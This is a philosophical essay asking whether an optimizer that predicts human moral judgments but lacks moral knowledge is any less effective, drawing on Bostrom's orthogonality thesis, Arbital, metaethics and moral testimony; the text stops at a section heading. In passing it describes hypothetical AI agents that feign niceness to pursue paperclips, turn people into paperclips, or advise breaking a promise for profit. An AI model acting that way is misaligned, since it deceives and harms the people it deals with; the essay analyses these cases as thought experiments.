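# Predicting human moral judgments versus knowing moral facts: does moral ignorance cost a capable optimizer anything?

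## The two kinds of knowledge and the argument that one of them is dispensable

A person can know that others will judge an act wrong without knowing whether it is wrong. The difference is seldom noticeable in ordinary life, because most people who can foresee the outrage also share it. It is easier to see in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, where writers have imagined agents that understand human beings extremely well but share none of their concerns. Such an agent might know everything about moral opinion without knowing anything about right and wrong. Would this ignorance make it worse at persuading, deceiving or cooperating than an equally clever agent that did know right from wrong?

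Suppose a flour merchant has promised a bakery a fixed price until spring, and the market price then rises. The merchant lets an agent that predicts people's behavior without error decide whether to keep the promise. Breaking it would bring in $9,000. The baker would be furious and would tell everyone she knows. Two other customers, who take promises seriously, would leave, taking $6,000 in trade with them. The merchant's own bookkeeper would think it shabby but say nothing. The agent predicts all of this correctly and recommends breaking the promise. If two more customers had been about to leave, it would have recommended keeping it. When asked whether breaking the promise is wrong, the agent can list the people who would say yes, but it has no view of its own, and its calculation didn't include one.

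### What the agent knows and what it lacks

The merchant's agent has *knowledge of moral judgments*, meaning it knows what people judge right or wrong and how they would judge new cases. It lacks *moral knowledge*, which is knowledge of whether an act is actually right or wrong. A *pure predictor* is an imagined agent with excellent knowledge of moral judgments and no moral knowledge.

Someone can know what people believed about morality without knowing whether they were right. In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Richard Boyd (1988) mentions the divine right of kings, which was widely acknowledged in the sixteenth century. A historian can establish who acknowledged it and whose interests it served without addressing whether kings had any such right. A perfect survey of present-day moral opinion would likewise leave open whether those opinions are correct.

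The remaining question has an answer only if there are moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) notes that, taken at face value, the claim that Nigel ought to keep his promise purports to report a fact, just as the claim that Nyx is a black cat does. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true. The version of *moral realism* that matters for the pure predictor also holds that some are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. Without that addition, a good enough survey of attitudes might amount to moral knowledge.

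Moral realists disagree about what sort of facts moral facts are. *Naturalist moral realism* holds that they are natural facts, for example facts about wellbeing or social cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) says that natural facts are usually understood as those that scientific methods can tell us about, but that philosophers agree on very little about how to make this precise. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are a kind of their own. The choice between these views affects how easy it is to imagine a pure predictor. If wrongness is partly a matter of damage to people's wellbeing, an agent that models people closely may already know the relevant facts, even if it doesn't classify them as moral. It could more easily miss moral facts if they were of a wholly separate kind.

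Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to state facts but are never true. If they are right, the question is easily settled, because nobody has moral knowledge and the pure predictor lacks nothing that anyone else has. Most specialists would not accept this answer. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Leonard Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26% towards anti-realism, which includes error theory and several milder views. So the interesting question is what an agent would lose by not knowing the moral facts, assuming there are some.

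### Intelligence without a moral faculty

An *optimizer*, such as the merchant's agent, selects actions by how well it expects them to achieve its goals, whatever those goals are. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong suggests a rough test for whether something has a goal, which is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If an agent ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. Armstrong also measures intelligence by how effectively an agent achieves its goals in general situations, regardless of how it works internally.

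Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" in nearly this sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. *Instrumental intelligence* is a convenient name for it. Bostrom acknowledges that many philosophers require more of a rational being, and he uses an example from Derek Parfit to show what his definition leaves out. Parfit's hedonist cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning for the things he does care about, which is enough for Bostrom to count him as intelligent.

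Given this definition of intelligence, Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence (an agent far more capable than any human) might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The qualifier "more or less" allows for some exceptions. Armstrong remarks that the thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent that wanted above all to be stupid would not remain intelligent for long, and a goal too complicated to store or check would severely impair the agent.

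The thesis is still disputed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that an absolute separation between intelligence and values is unrealistic, because knowledge and values evolved together in living organisms to serve survival and growth. This is plausible for organisms, but it is less relevant to what someone could build, which is what Bostrom's "in principle" is about.

The objection that leads to the pure predictor is that there may be moral facts that nobody can fully grasp without being moved to act on them. A superintelligence would surely grasp these facts and be moved by them, so it could not be bent on something terrible. Bostrom grants, for the sake of argument, that any fully rational agent would comprehend the moral facts and that comprehending them necessarily motivates. He replies that the orthogonality thesis could still hold if an agent could have "impeccable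 instrumental rationality even whilst lacking some other faculty" that full rationality or full comprehension of the moral facts requires.

The reply works because, on the view Bostrom grants, moral facts motivate only agents who comprehend them. An agent without the faculty needed to comprehend them won't be motivated by them, so it can have any level of instrumental intelligence and keep its original goal. The reply holds even if moral facts exist and motivate in this way.

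Bostrom also defends the orthogonality thesis in ways that do not depend on the missing faculty. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its moral beliefs supplied. Or it might be so alien that it had nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

The passage on the missing faculty is a conditional, though, and Bostrom does not argue that its condition holds. It is easy to grant that moral comprehension doesn't help with counting sand. But some goals depend on other people, who have to sign the contract or decide not to look too closely, and the claim that an agent without moral comprehension could pursue those goals just as well is substantial. A handicap in dealing with people would matter a good deal to those people, but it would not by itself refute Bostrom, who adds in a parenthesis that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental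 rationality in every domain.

### Not knowing and not caring

A superintelligence might fail to act morally because it doesn't know what is right, or because it knows and doesn't care. Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, separates three conditions that must all hold for moral facts to force a superintelligence to behave well: an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and any such agent that has learned it is compelled to act on it. He points out that philosophers contest all three.

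Most discussion of the orthogonality thesis concerns the last condition. Dung, for instance, stresses that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, and might write excellent ethics papers, while caring only about paperclips. Motivational internalists and their opponents have long disagreed about whether an agent unmoved by its moral conclusions would really be making moral judgments. But as Dung describes it, the paperclip-maker is not a pure predictor, because it has the right moral answers and just doesn't care about them.

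Whether moral ignorance makes an optimizer less effective is a separate question from whether moral knowledge motivates. Suppose that grasping moral facts does motivate, and that two agents both start out wanting to swindle a bakery. The one that comes to understand why swindling is wrong may give up the plan, while the ignorant one carries on and gets the money. Ignorance looks like an advantage when measured by the original goal, but only because knowledge changed the other agent's goal. To isolate what moral knowledge contributes as knowledge, we have to compare two optimizers with the same goal, evidence and computing power, one of which also knows the moral facts but is, by stipulation, unmoved by them. If that optimizer achieves the goal better, moral ignorance is a disadvantage.

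### Why a very capable agent might lack moral knowledge

Bostrom does not say what the missing faculty might be. Sympathy is one candidate with a long history. The *sympathy requirement* is the claim that only a being that can feel with or for others can acquire moral knowledge. If it is true, a machine might get better at planning and prediction without limit and still never acquire moral knowledge.

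Boyd, a naturalist moral realist, argues that sympathy gives normal human beings both motivation and information. Imagining ourselves in another person's place motivates us by making us pleased or distressed on their behalf. It also lets us recognize how well or badly they are faring and anticipate how various changes would affect them. Boyd takes the moral good to be a cluster of things that satisfy fundamental human needs, so he thinks a person deficient in sympathy will tend to misjudge moral facts as well as being unmoved by them. He compares this deficit to a perceptual one.

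Boyd, however, presents the link between sympathy and moral knowledge as a contingent fact about human psychology. He allows that other "cognizing systems" might assess moral facts with no sympathy at all, by applying a powerful theory of human psychology, and suggests that some sociopaths and con artists may do this already. On his naturalism, an agent with a good enough theory of what helps and harms people would know moral facts and be indifferent to them, so it would not be a pure predictor.

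In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) defends something closer to the full requirement, based on sentience (the capacity to feel pleasure and pain). She argues that to understand what it means to inflict pain, one must have felt some, though not necessarily the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labor. For a machine that feels nothing, "values" would at most be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight, which is roughly how the merchant's agent handled the baker's anger.

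Jen Semler (2025) takes the other side in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. The feeling of being bound by a promise, or of having someone break one, may enrich a person's concept of a promise, but she thinks an agent can have the concept without either feeling. Likewise, she thinks an agent that has never felt pain could know that those in pain want it to stop, how pain changes what they do, and that causing it is bad. Semler accepts that her case is partly speculative, since no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness. Anyone attracted to the sympathy requirement will also ask how the agent could know that causing pain is bad, when it may have learned only that people think so. Semler replies that her opponents need to explain why feeling, and only feeling, could make the difference. Neither side has a decisive argument, so the sympathy requirement is a reason to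 take the pure predictor seriously, but it falls well short of showing that a superintelligence would be one.

### The no-cost argument

The *no-cost claim* is that lacking moral knowledge does not reduce an agent's ability to achieve its goals. The claim has to exclude goals that refer to moral facts, because an agent whose goal is to do whatever is right would be worse off for not knowing what is right. Armstrong similarly excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

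The closest existing statement of the claim is in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment. The article describes an agent that wants only to make paperclips, and says such an agent can be built "entirely out of is-questions". The agent asks how many paperclips an action would produce, and which action would produce a great many. It never asks which outcome is better, so it doesn't disagree with anyone about the value of human life when it takes people apart for their atoms. It can also pretend to be nice for as long as that helps it make paperclips.

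Arbital then considers someone who insists that any mind that understands what is right must be moved by it, and lists several things this person might say about the paperclip-maker. They might say that it does not truly understand rightness, even though it predicts with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about rightness and has no other predictive deficit. This reply describes a pure predictor and assumes the no-cost claim. They might instead say that the paperclip-maker must fall short of being an intact mind in some way that makes it less capable, which denies the no-cost claim. Arbital does not work through the case for either reply.

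Bostrom's definition of intelligence and Arbital's is-questions together suggest how the case for the no-cost claim would go. Stated as a reconstruction, since neither source sets it out in this form, it has three premises:

1. Success in dealing with people requires only predicting their responses and acting on the predictions.
2. An agent without moral knowledge can make those predictions.
3. Moral facts add no predictive information to facts about people's judgments and other non-moral facts.

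Therefore moral ignorance costs an agent nothing strategically.

The story of the flour merchant's agent makes the argument look almost too easy, because it stipulates that the agent's forecasts are perfect. The premises are needed to show that an agent could make such forecasts without moral knowledge, and that they would be as useful as they seem.

To refute premise 1, one would need an outcome that depends on what the agent is, and not only on what it can foresee and do. Suppose the bakery's lawyer can inspect the agent's inner workings and refuses to deal with any agent that does not know that breaking promises is wrong. A pure predictor would forecast the refusal perfectly and still lose the contract. Bostrom describes agents that miss out on good deals because partners cannot trust them, and that might adopt honoring commitments as a final goal and let others verify it. But a goal of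 keeping one's word is not moral knowledge. A counterexample to premise 1 would therefore need partners who look for the knowledge itself and would not accept any reliable disposition in its place.

Premise 2 is about how an agent comes to know what people will judge. Someone with a recording of a comedy audience doesn't need a sense of humor to know who laughed, but predicting who will laugh at a new joke may require getting the joke. If moral judgment is like that, an agent without moral knowledge would mispredict people's judgments about new cases, such as a kind of promise that no one had made before. Such errors would count against the premise if they persisted however much non-moral information and computing power the agent had, and if an otherwise identical agent with moral knowledge avoided them. Ordinary mistakes from too little data would not. The premise would also be weakened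 if the agent without moral knowledge could match the other only by using far more time or data, since its ignorance would then be a disadvantage, though one it could overcome.

Premise 3 would remain in question even if premise 2 were secure, because people may respond to more than their own opinions. Write R for how people will respond, J for what they judge, N for the other non-moral facts the agent has, and M for the moral facts. The premise is then that

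P(R | J, N, M) = P(R | J, N).

This means that once the agent has J and N, learning M would not change any of its forecasts. Real agents never have all the non-moral facts, so the equation has to hold for the incomplete set an agent would have. Naturalists will also ask what belongs in N, since on their view some facts about the baker's losses may be moral facts.

To refute premise 3, a critic could describe two towns where landlords evict tenants and the pure predictor's records of incomes, grievances and stated opinions are the same. The evictions are unjust in only one town, and an agent that knew which one would correctly expect more unrest there. The pure predictor would give both towns the same odds of unrest. Its defenders would answer that the towns must also differ in some non-moral way, which it could have looked for instead. The critic would then have to show that the pure predictor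 could not have found that difference, or could not have known it mattered, without first knowing which evictions were unjust.

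## What an agent that only predicts moral judgments lacks

The flour merchant's agent could learn to use the word "wrong" without anyone ever noticing a mistake. If the bookkeeper asked whether breaking the promise to the bakery would be wrong, the agent could say yes, and she would agree. But the agent would mean only that people in their community would call breaking the promise wrong. What the agent lacks depends on what else the bookkeeper means by "wrong".

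### "Wrong" in inverted commas

R. M. Hare, in *The language of morals*, held that value-words have two kinds of meaning. "This is a good knife" gives information about the knife, perhaps that it is sharp, and also recommends it. A speaker can keep the information and drop the recommendation. Someone who uses a moral word this way makes an *inverted-commas judgment*, as if the word were in quotation marks, so "wrong" means only "what people call wrong". Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, describes such a judgment as in effect a sociological claim.

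The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes an unrepentant criminal who wants a lighter sentence and tells the judge, in a remorseful tone, that he knows what he did was "wrong". He means only that other people call it wrong, and he hopes the judge won't notice. The merchant's agent need not be hiding anything, and if the bookkeeper asked what it meant, it could tell her.

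Lenman also argues that people could not use moral words only in this way. Suppose everyone in a town meant by "wrong" just "what my neighbors consider wrong". To decide whether breaking a promise is wrong, the baker would have to find out what her neighbors consider wrong, which would be whatever they think their own neighbors consider wrong, and so on. She would never reach anyone's opinion about promises. Lenman compares this to a contest in which entrants rank photographs of women by beauty and win by matching the other entrants' rankings. People can play because they have ordinary opinions about beauty and can guess each other's. If people used the word "beauty" only in the contest, the entrants would have no such opinions to guess.

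An agent that only predicts moral judgments can succeed as long as other agents have moral opinions of their own. Depending on them is not in itself a handicap, any more than depending on the weather is a handicap for a weather forecaster. But a society made up entirely of such predictors would have no moral opinions to predict.

### Does an amoralist make moral judgments?

Bromwich's *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* retells Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's story about Patrick, who could help a politically persecuted stranger at no apparent risk to himself. His acquaintance Virginia tells him he has a moral obligation to help. Patrick readily agrees but says he can't be bothered, and he never shows any regret. He is an *amoralist*, someone who appears to make moral judgments competently but is unmoved by them. Psychopaths are the usual candidates for real-life examples of amoralists.

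David Brink thinks that amoralists make real moral judgments. If he is right, they refute *motivational internalism*, the view that sincerely judging an act wrong necessarily brings some motivation not to do it. As an externalist, Brink thinks moral judgments usually motivate people only because of what people happen to be like. Internalists have to describe Patrick differently. Hare says that Patrick makes inverted-commas judgments. Michael Smith, whom Bromwich quotes, says that the best we can say of amoralists is that they "try to make moral judgements but fail". Smith does allow that people whose depression has sapped their motivation judge sincerely, because his internalism applies only to agents who are free of practical irrationality.

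Whether Patrick differs from the merchant's agent depends on who is right in this dispute. If Hare is right, Patrick's "I ought to help" reports what people like Virginia think, and he may know no more on this subject than a pure predictor. On Brink's view, Patrick knows something that a pure predictor doesn't, but he is indifferent to it.

Smith's main argument for internalism starts from how closely people's motives follow their moral opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic until Thomson persuades her that abortion is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting. An internalist can explain this by the nature of moral judgment. According to Smith, an externalist has to credit Jones with a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith finds this an unattractive picture of a good person, who ought to care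 directly about things like justice and the welfare of loved ones. Externalists reply that a person can care both about these things and about doing right, and that a wish to do right can grow into a direct concern for the people it leads her to help. This reply seems fair. The argument also concerns people whose motives shift with their moral opinions, so it has little bearing on an optimizer whose motives never do.

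Brink complains that the inverted-commas reading does not take the amoralist seriously enough. Lenman answers that if the reading accounts for everything that people like Patrick say and do, their existence is no evidence for externalism. He also imagines a planet called Amorality, where "moral scientists" in university departments discover the moral facts better than we do and record them carefully, but nobody ever acts on them or wants to. Lenman thinks this story is absurd, and that externalists can't explain why. They might say that moral facts are facts about human flourishing, which human beings could hardly all be indifferent to. But then even one indifferent human being would be almost as hard to believe in, and Brink's argument requires that such a person be possible.

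This is a much bigger problem for Brink than for someone who thinks a machine could be indifferent to morality. A paperclip-maker has no stake in human flourishing, so its indifference needs no special explanation. It also wouldn't be on the planet Amorality, because it would learn its moral vocabulary from people who do care, and their use of the words could give the words a meaning.

Externalists usually credit the amoralist with understanding because he applies moral words to the right acts. Bromwich objects that applying a word correctly is not enough, and borrows an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Albert speaks excellent English and can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone, but he doesn't understand what a sofa is. He has come to believe that sofas are works of art or religious artifacts, that most of them would collapse under any real weight, and that people who remember sitting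 on them are mostly deluded.

The example fits the pure predictor even better than the amoralist, because a pure predictor is good at sorting acts as people would sort them. The example has one weakness, which Bromwich partly concedes. Albert reveals his lack of understanding as soon as he talks about sofas, whereas an amoralist may say only sensible things about morality. A good enough predictor would also say only sensible things, since it could foresee which remarks would sound odd. If it lacks understanding, nobody could discover this by listening for ordinary mistakes.

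Metaethicists are almost evenly divided over internalism. In the survey that Dung cites, about 41% accepted or leaned towards it and about 45% towards externalism. Dung argues that the outcome matters less for superintelligence than it seems to, and for the sake of argument grants a strong internalism that allows no exceptions for irrational or abnormal agents. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitation. Strong internalism allows this and implies only that the superintelligence did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting". Internalism is a claim about what we may properly call a moral judgment, so denying that the machine makes moral judgments takes away none of its abilities.

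The point seems right, but it complicates the test of the no-cost claim, which needs an optimizer that knows the moral facts and is unmoved by them. A strong internalist would say that no such optimizer could exist, because knowing that an act is wrong requires judging it wrong, and that judgment brings some motivation not to do it. Internalists allow stronger desires to outweigh moral motivation, so the test can easily be repaired by giving the knowing optimizer a reluctance to break promises so faint that a one-dollar profit overcomes it. Any difference in results larger than a dollar would then come from what the optimizer knows.

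### An anthropologist, an atheist and two communities

Suppose an anthropologist lives among people who never say a dead person's name during the year of mourning. She writes in her notebook that saying the name is "wrong", meaning that the villagers consider it wrong. Eventually she can also predict whether they would be offended by a nickname, or by the name of a living cousin who shares it. A pure predictor would make the same entries. But the anthropologist can also use "wrong" to make a judgment of her own. She can ask herself whether it would be wrong to say the name in front of the widow, and she may conclude that it would, because it would hurt the widow. If the pure predictor tried to answer the same question, it would only produce another prediction about what the villagers or the anthropologist would say.

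Lenman points out that an atheist may think he interprets Scripture better than believers do, and may be right. Such an atheist could tell a bishop that a popular reform contradicts the church's own doctrine. Similarly, an agent that only predicts moral judgments could do more than report what most people think. It could tell the bookkeeper that her tolerance of the broken promise doesn't fit the standards she applies to everyone else.

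An agent that only predicts moral judgments has to stay fairly close to the views it is interpreting. Lenman says that he could intelligibly hold the weirdest religious beliefs himself, such as that the gods are a gang of malevolent tadpoles, but that if he offered this as an interpretation of Saint Paul, nobody would understand what he was doing. Similarly, a moral reformer can reject nearly everything her neighbors believe about right and wrong. A pure predictor might foresee her speeches and who would be persuaded by them, but it could not be a reformer itself.

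Unlike a pure predictor, the atheist has an opinion about whether the theology is true. He thinks it is false, which makes him more like an error theorist about morality. A scholar of religion who had never asked whether any god exists would be more like the pure predictor.

The agent's lack of a moral opinion is easiest to notice when people disagree. Suppose people in a hill town think a merchant who promised a fixed price must keep it whatever the market does, while people in a nearby port think a market rise of more than a third releases him. The merchant's agent predicts that if he broke his promise after such a rise, the hill people would condemn him and the port people would excuse him. Both predictions are true, even though the two groups contradict each other. If someone asks the agent which group is right, it has no answer.

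The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes an objection to moral relativism by G. E. Moore. Moore argued that if each side in a moral dispute between cultures were only stating what its own culture accepts, the two sides would be talking about different things and would not be disagreeing. By the same reasoning, a complete record of what each culture accepts leaves out what they disagree about.

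The two towns can be talking about the same thing even if their beliefs about it have little in common. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) explains this by comparing moral terms to words for natural kinds. People once had very different beliefs about what water is, but the word referred to the same stuff, and their beliefs did not determine what it referred to. If there are moral kinds too, the hill town and the port can be arguing about the same question, and at least one of them is wrong.

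But the example does not prove that the agent is missing a fact, because it might only be missing an attitude. Charles Stevenson thought people can disagree in attitude, with one side for something and the other against it, even if neither view is true or false.

### From what people judge to what is wrong

The agent might try to use human judgments as evidence of whether an act is wrong. If people are usually right about moral questions, and they would judge the act wrong, then it is probably wrong. The agent is already very good at predicting what people would judge.

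Write W for "the act is wrong" and J for "people judge it wrong". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the act is wrong, given that people judge it so, is

P(W | J) = P(J | W) P(W) / [P(J | W) P(W) + P(J | not W) P(not W)].

Suppose the agent starts with even odds that an act is wrong, and that people condemn 90% of wrong acts and 20% of other acts. Learning that people condemn the act then raises the probability that it is wrong from 50% to about 82%. But if people condemn 90% of acts in both groups, the probability stays at 50%. The agent can predict very accurately whether people will condemn an act, but it can't work out these two rates from that alone. It would also need a way to tell which acts are wrong that doesn't rely on people's judgments.

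The agent could ask people how reliable they are, but their answers would be further judgments. It could also give less weight to judgments made under poor conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions personal bias, the grip of an ideology, and abnormal depression or fear as examples, and notes that someone facing the death penalty may not be able to think about capital punishment objectively. The agent might also treat widespread agreement as a sign that the judgments are reliable. There is evidence that all cultures value benevolence and fairness, and people everywhere think one should wade into a pond to save a drowning toddler even if it ruins one's suit.

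Agreement among many observers often comes from their all observing the same thing, but it can also come from a shared bias. On a widely accepted view, humans have their moral values because those values helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and they would have helped whether or not they were correct. The agent would make the same forecasts whether people agree about morality because they observe moral facts or because they share a bias.

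Humans are hardly better placed, though. No one has checked human moral judgment against an independent measure, and children take it largely on trust. A child whose parents have told her that cruelty is wrong seems to know that it is, even though she could not show that her parents are reliable. Philosophers disagree about when trusting what others say gives us knowledge, especially on moral matters. But if the child can know in this way, it is hard to see why the agent could not, provided that people are reliable and the agent has good reason to trust them. It would then have secondhand moral knowledge and would no longer be a pure predictor. Without a reason to trust them, it can only predict their judgments and guess that those judgments are correct.

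Knowing that an act is wrong is different from understanding why. Alison Hills drew this distinction in her 2009 work on moral testimony. She took moral understanding to involve being able to explain why an act is wrong and to reach the right conclusion for oneself in similar cases. People often want this understanding from each other. We would think it odd if a grown man avoided cruelty only because a reliable friend had told him to.

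The merchant's agent could produce explanations, since it can predict which ones people would accept, but people sometimes accept bad ones. Suppose the hill people believe that broken promises bring hail. The agent will offer them hail as the reason for keeping the bargain. In new cases, it will correctly predict that they will condemn whatever they think brings hail. But someone who understood why promise-breaking is wrong would not mention hail. The agent could leave hail out, and improve its explanations considerably, by predicting what the hill people would say if they learned how hail forms, but it would still be relying on what better-informed people would accept.

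Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, makes a similar distinction for language models. On Lu's account, a system that generates moral verdicts, however satisfying, is not reasoning morally unless it can also derive the principles it should abide by. Lu thinks current language models fail this condition because they produce their verdicts by predicting the next piece of a sentence. That reason isn't sufficient, because a system trained to predict text might derive moral principles as a way of predicting it well.

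The sympathy requirement would rule out even second-hand moral knowledge if a being that cannot feel with or for others could not have the concept of wrongness at all. The agent might then reason flawlessly to the conclusion that an act is wrong, but by "wrong" it would mean only what people call wrong. Sawyer (2014), in *Minds and Morals*, argues, however, that people can grasp concepts partially, and uses this to try to resolve the dispute between internalists and externalists. A person blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red because others have told her, although there is something about red that she doesn't grasp. An unfeeling agent might know in the same way that cruelty is wrong.

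On this view, moral knowledge has to start with someone who can feel, but others can then pass it on to an agent that feels nothing. Those who think that everyone with moral knowledge must be able to feel would have to explain why it can't be passed on in this way, when knowledge of colors can. Sympathy seems more likely to be necessary for moral understanding than for every piece of moral knowledge.

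Second-hand moral knowledge would probably be of no use to the agent in dealing with people. It would have worked out the moral conclusion from judgments and other facts that it already had. Write V for that conclusion, R for how people will respond, and N for the other non-moral facts. Since the agent has computed V from J and N,

P(R | J, N, V) = P(R | J, N).

At most, V could save computing time by summarizing a long calculation. So if moral knowledge makes an optimizer better at predicting people, that knowledge must come from something other than the judgments it already predicts.

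### How the gap depends on the nature of morality

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is good because it is good, or whether it is good because they love it. The same question applies to human judgment. An agent that treats people's judgments as measurements of moral facts assumes that, when people judge well, they condemn acts because the acts are wrong. Some philosophers think instead that acts are wrong because people would condemn them under the right conditions. On that view, an agent that can predict that condemnation may already know everything there is to know about wrongness.

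Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, discusses a convenient way of sorting the theories by three questions, which he takes from Alexander Miller and Seth Whittington. Does a moral judgment such as "it is right to keep the promise" express a belief about an objective matter of fact? Are any such beliefs true? Are any of them justified? Expressivists answer no to the first question because they think that moral judgments express attitudes. Error theorists answer yes to the first and no to the second. Realists usually answer yes to all three. Someone could also hold that some moral beliefs are true but that we have no reliable way of finding out which. In that case, neither a pure predictor nor anyone else would have moral knowledge.

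| Theory | What would make an act wrong | What a pure predictor lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural relativism | The standards of a particular culture | Nothing, once it knows which culture is in question |
| Ideal-observer and response-dependent theories | How people would respond to it under ideal conditions | Perhaps nothing, if it can predict ideal responses |
| Naturalist moral realism | Natural facts, such as its effects on wellbeing | A moral description of facts it may already know |
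| Non-naturalist moral realism | Moral facts of a separate kind | Those facts |
| Expressivism | No fact: to call it wrong is to express an attitude | The attitude |
| Error theory | Nothing | Nothing |

An ideal-observer theorist thinks that an act is wrong if a fully informed and impartial observer would disapprove of it. Smith defends a similar view. On his account, someone who judges an act right has a belief about what all of us would want if we were fully rational. In his original theory, as Smith (2024) describes it in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, fully rational people would have no false beliefs and would know everything relevant. Their desires would fit together and would persist when they vividly imagined what they desired. To rule out idiosyncrasy, Smith added that they would all converge on the same desires.

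Smith means to describe in natural terms what everyone would want when fully rational, so an agent with a good enough theory of psychology could in principle calculate it. If the merchant's agent worked out that everyone, when fully rational, would want the promise kept, it would have found the fact that makes keeping the promise right. By Smith's standards, the agent would then be irrational if it had no desire to see the promise kept, but it could still plan as well as before.

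Calculating this would be much harder than predicting the baker's anger, because the agent has plenty of data about actual people but none about fully rational ones, and would have to extrapolate a long way. It might also find that fully rational people would not agree. Smith accepts that talk of moral obligation would then rest on a false presupposition, and that error theorists would be right. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, objects to the comparison with color that some theories of this kind use. When we see red, something in the object produces a perception in us. Jaffro argues that a responsible agent does not respond in this sense to what seems morally required, because the agent appreciates values. If so, a forecast of ideal responses might still leave out the values that ideal agents would appreciate.

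Smith now thinks that his original argument for this theory fails, although he still holds a similar view of value and has a new argument for it. He also allows that people's ordinary moral concepts may vary more than he once supposed. If they do, a forecast of what fully rational people would want might answer one person's question about whether the act was wrong but fail to address another person's.

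For naturalist moral realists, the pure predictor may be like a chemist who knows all about H2O but lacks the concept of water. She knows that there is H2O in the glass, which is the same fact as there being water in it, but she could not describe it as water. Suppose, as a deliberately crude theory, that an act is wrong just when some alternative would produce a better balance of pleasure over pain. A pure predictor might know that breaking a particular promise has this property without knowing that the property is wrongness. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström imagines a superintelligence that wants only to win games of Go. It can easily work out that killing everyone would leave the world with less pleasure relative to suffering, and its likely reaction is "Yes, but so what".

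The pure predictor is better informed than the chemist, because it also knows everything about how people use the word "wrong". All it lacks is the information that the word refers to a particular natural property. It might guess this from the way people's considered judgments follow the balance of pleasure and pain. Until it does, it is ignorant of an identity, but it need not have missed any feature of the promise, the baker or the town. If morality is like this, it is hard to see how the agent's ignorance could make its forecasts much worse.

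Lenman would say that this understates what is missing. He imagines that the scientists of Amorality never eat and know nothing of creatures that do. They discover a property shared by all and only the things we find delicious. Our chefs would be delighted with their results, but Lenman denies that the scientists have been studying deliciousness, a concept they lack. Unlike us, they can't know that these things are delicious. A naturalist can accept the story and reply that the scientists lack a way of thinking about the property, and perhaps a reason to care about it, but have not missed any further property of the food.

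Non-naturalists think moral facts are further facts, beyond any about people and their surroundings, so no amount of information about those amounts to moral knowledge. They think we learn moral facts through a kind of intuition or reason that they often compare to our grasp of mathematics. How much a pure predictor lacks then depends on how general these intuitions are. Henry Sidgwick thought a few self-evident axioms, about things like benevolence and justice, were enough to derive what we ought to do once we know the other facts. On his view, a pure predictor would lack only these axioms. Moral particularists think we have to see the moral significance of each case for ourselves, so they would say a pure predictor is missing something in every case.

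If expressivists are right, the pure predictor is like someone who knows which team every football supporter in the country supports but doesn't support one. No further fact about football would make this person a supporter. Some expressivists accept moral truth and knowledge in an undemanding sense, and would say that the agent lacks moral knowledge too, because it has no moral attitudes. Giving it those attitudes would change what it wants, which might make it better or worse at getting flour sold, but we could not attribute the difference to information.

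If error theorists are right, there is no moral knowledge for the agent to lack. J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, nevertheless thought that making moral judgments helps groups gain the benefits of cooperation. If he was right on both points, an agent could be worse off for lacking moral beliefs even though all such beliefs are false.

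## Whether an outsider can learn to apply moral concepts

Unlike the merchant's agent, a real forecaster of moral judgments has to learn from cases people have already judged and then predict their judgments of cases nobody has judged yet. According to Premise 2 of the no-cost argument, an agent could do this without moral knowledge. The strongest philosophical objection comes from John McDowell, who argued in 1981 that someone outside a community's moral outlook could not learn to apply its moral words to new cases. If he is right, a pure predictor would fail on new cases, where prediction is most useful because there are no existing judgments to look up.

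### Thick and thin concepts

The objection is easiest to follow with words like "cruel", "brave" and "tactful". Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, imagines telling someone that Maddy is bad, and then that she is wicked. Both words express disapproval, but "wicked" gives a better idea of how Maddy treats people. Philosophers call general moral concepts such as good, bad, right and wrong *thin*, and more specific ones such as wicked, cruel and brave *thick*. The label "thick" comes from Bernard Williams, who described thick concepts as both "world-guided and action-guiding" (quoted in Davis 2022, *Thick concepts and reasons for action*). For example, whether a remark is tactless depends on what the speaker says and to whom, and its tactlessness is usually a reason not to make it.

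Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive part of a thick concept can be separated from the evaluative part. If Hare's two-part account of value-words is right, anyone could learn the descriptive part of "kind" without approving of anything. Kirchin thinks that thick concepts have no separable descriptive part, and that they are just as evaluative as thin ones, only more specific.

### McDowell's outsider

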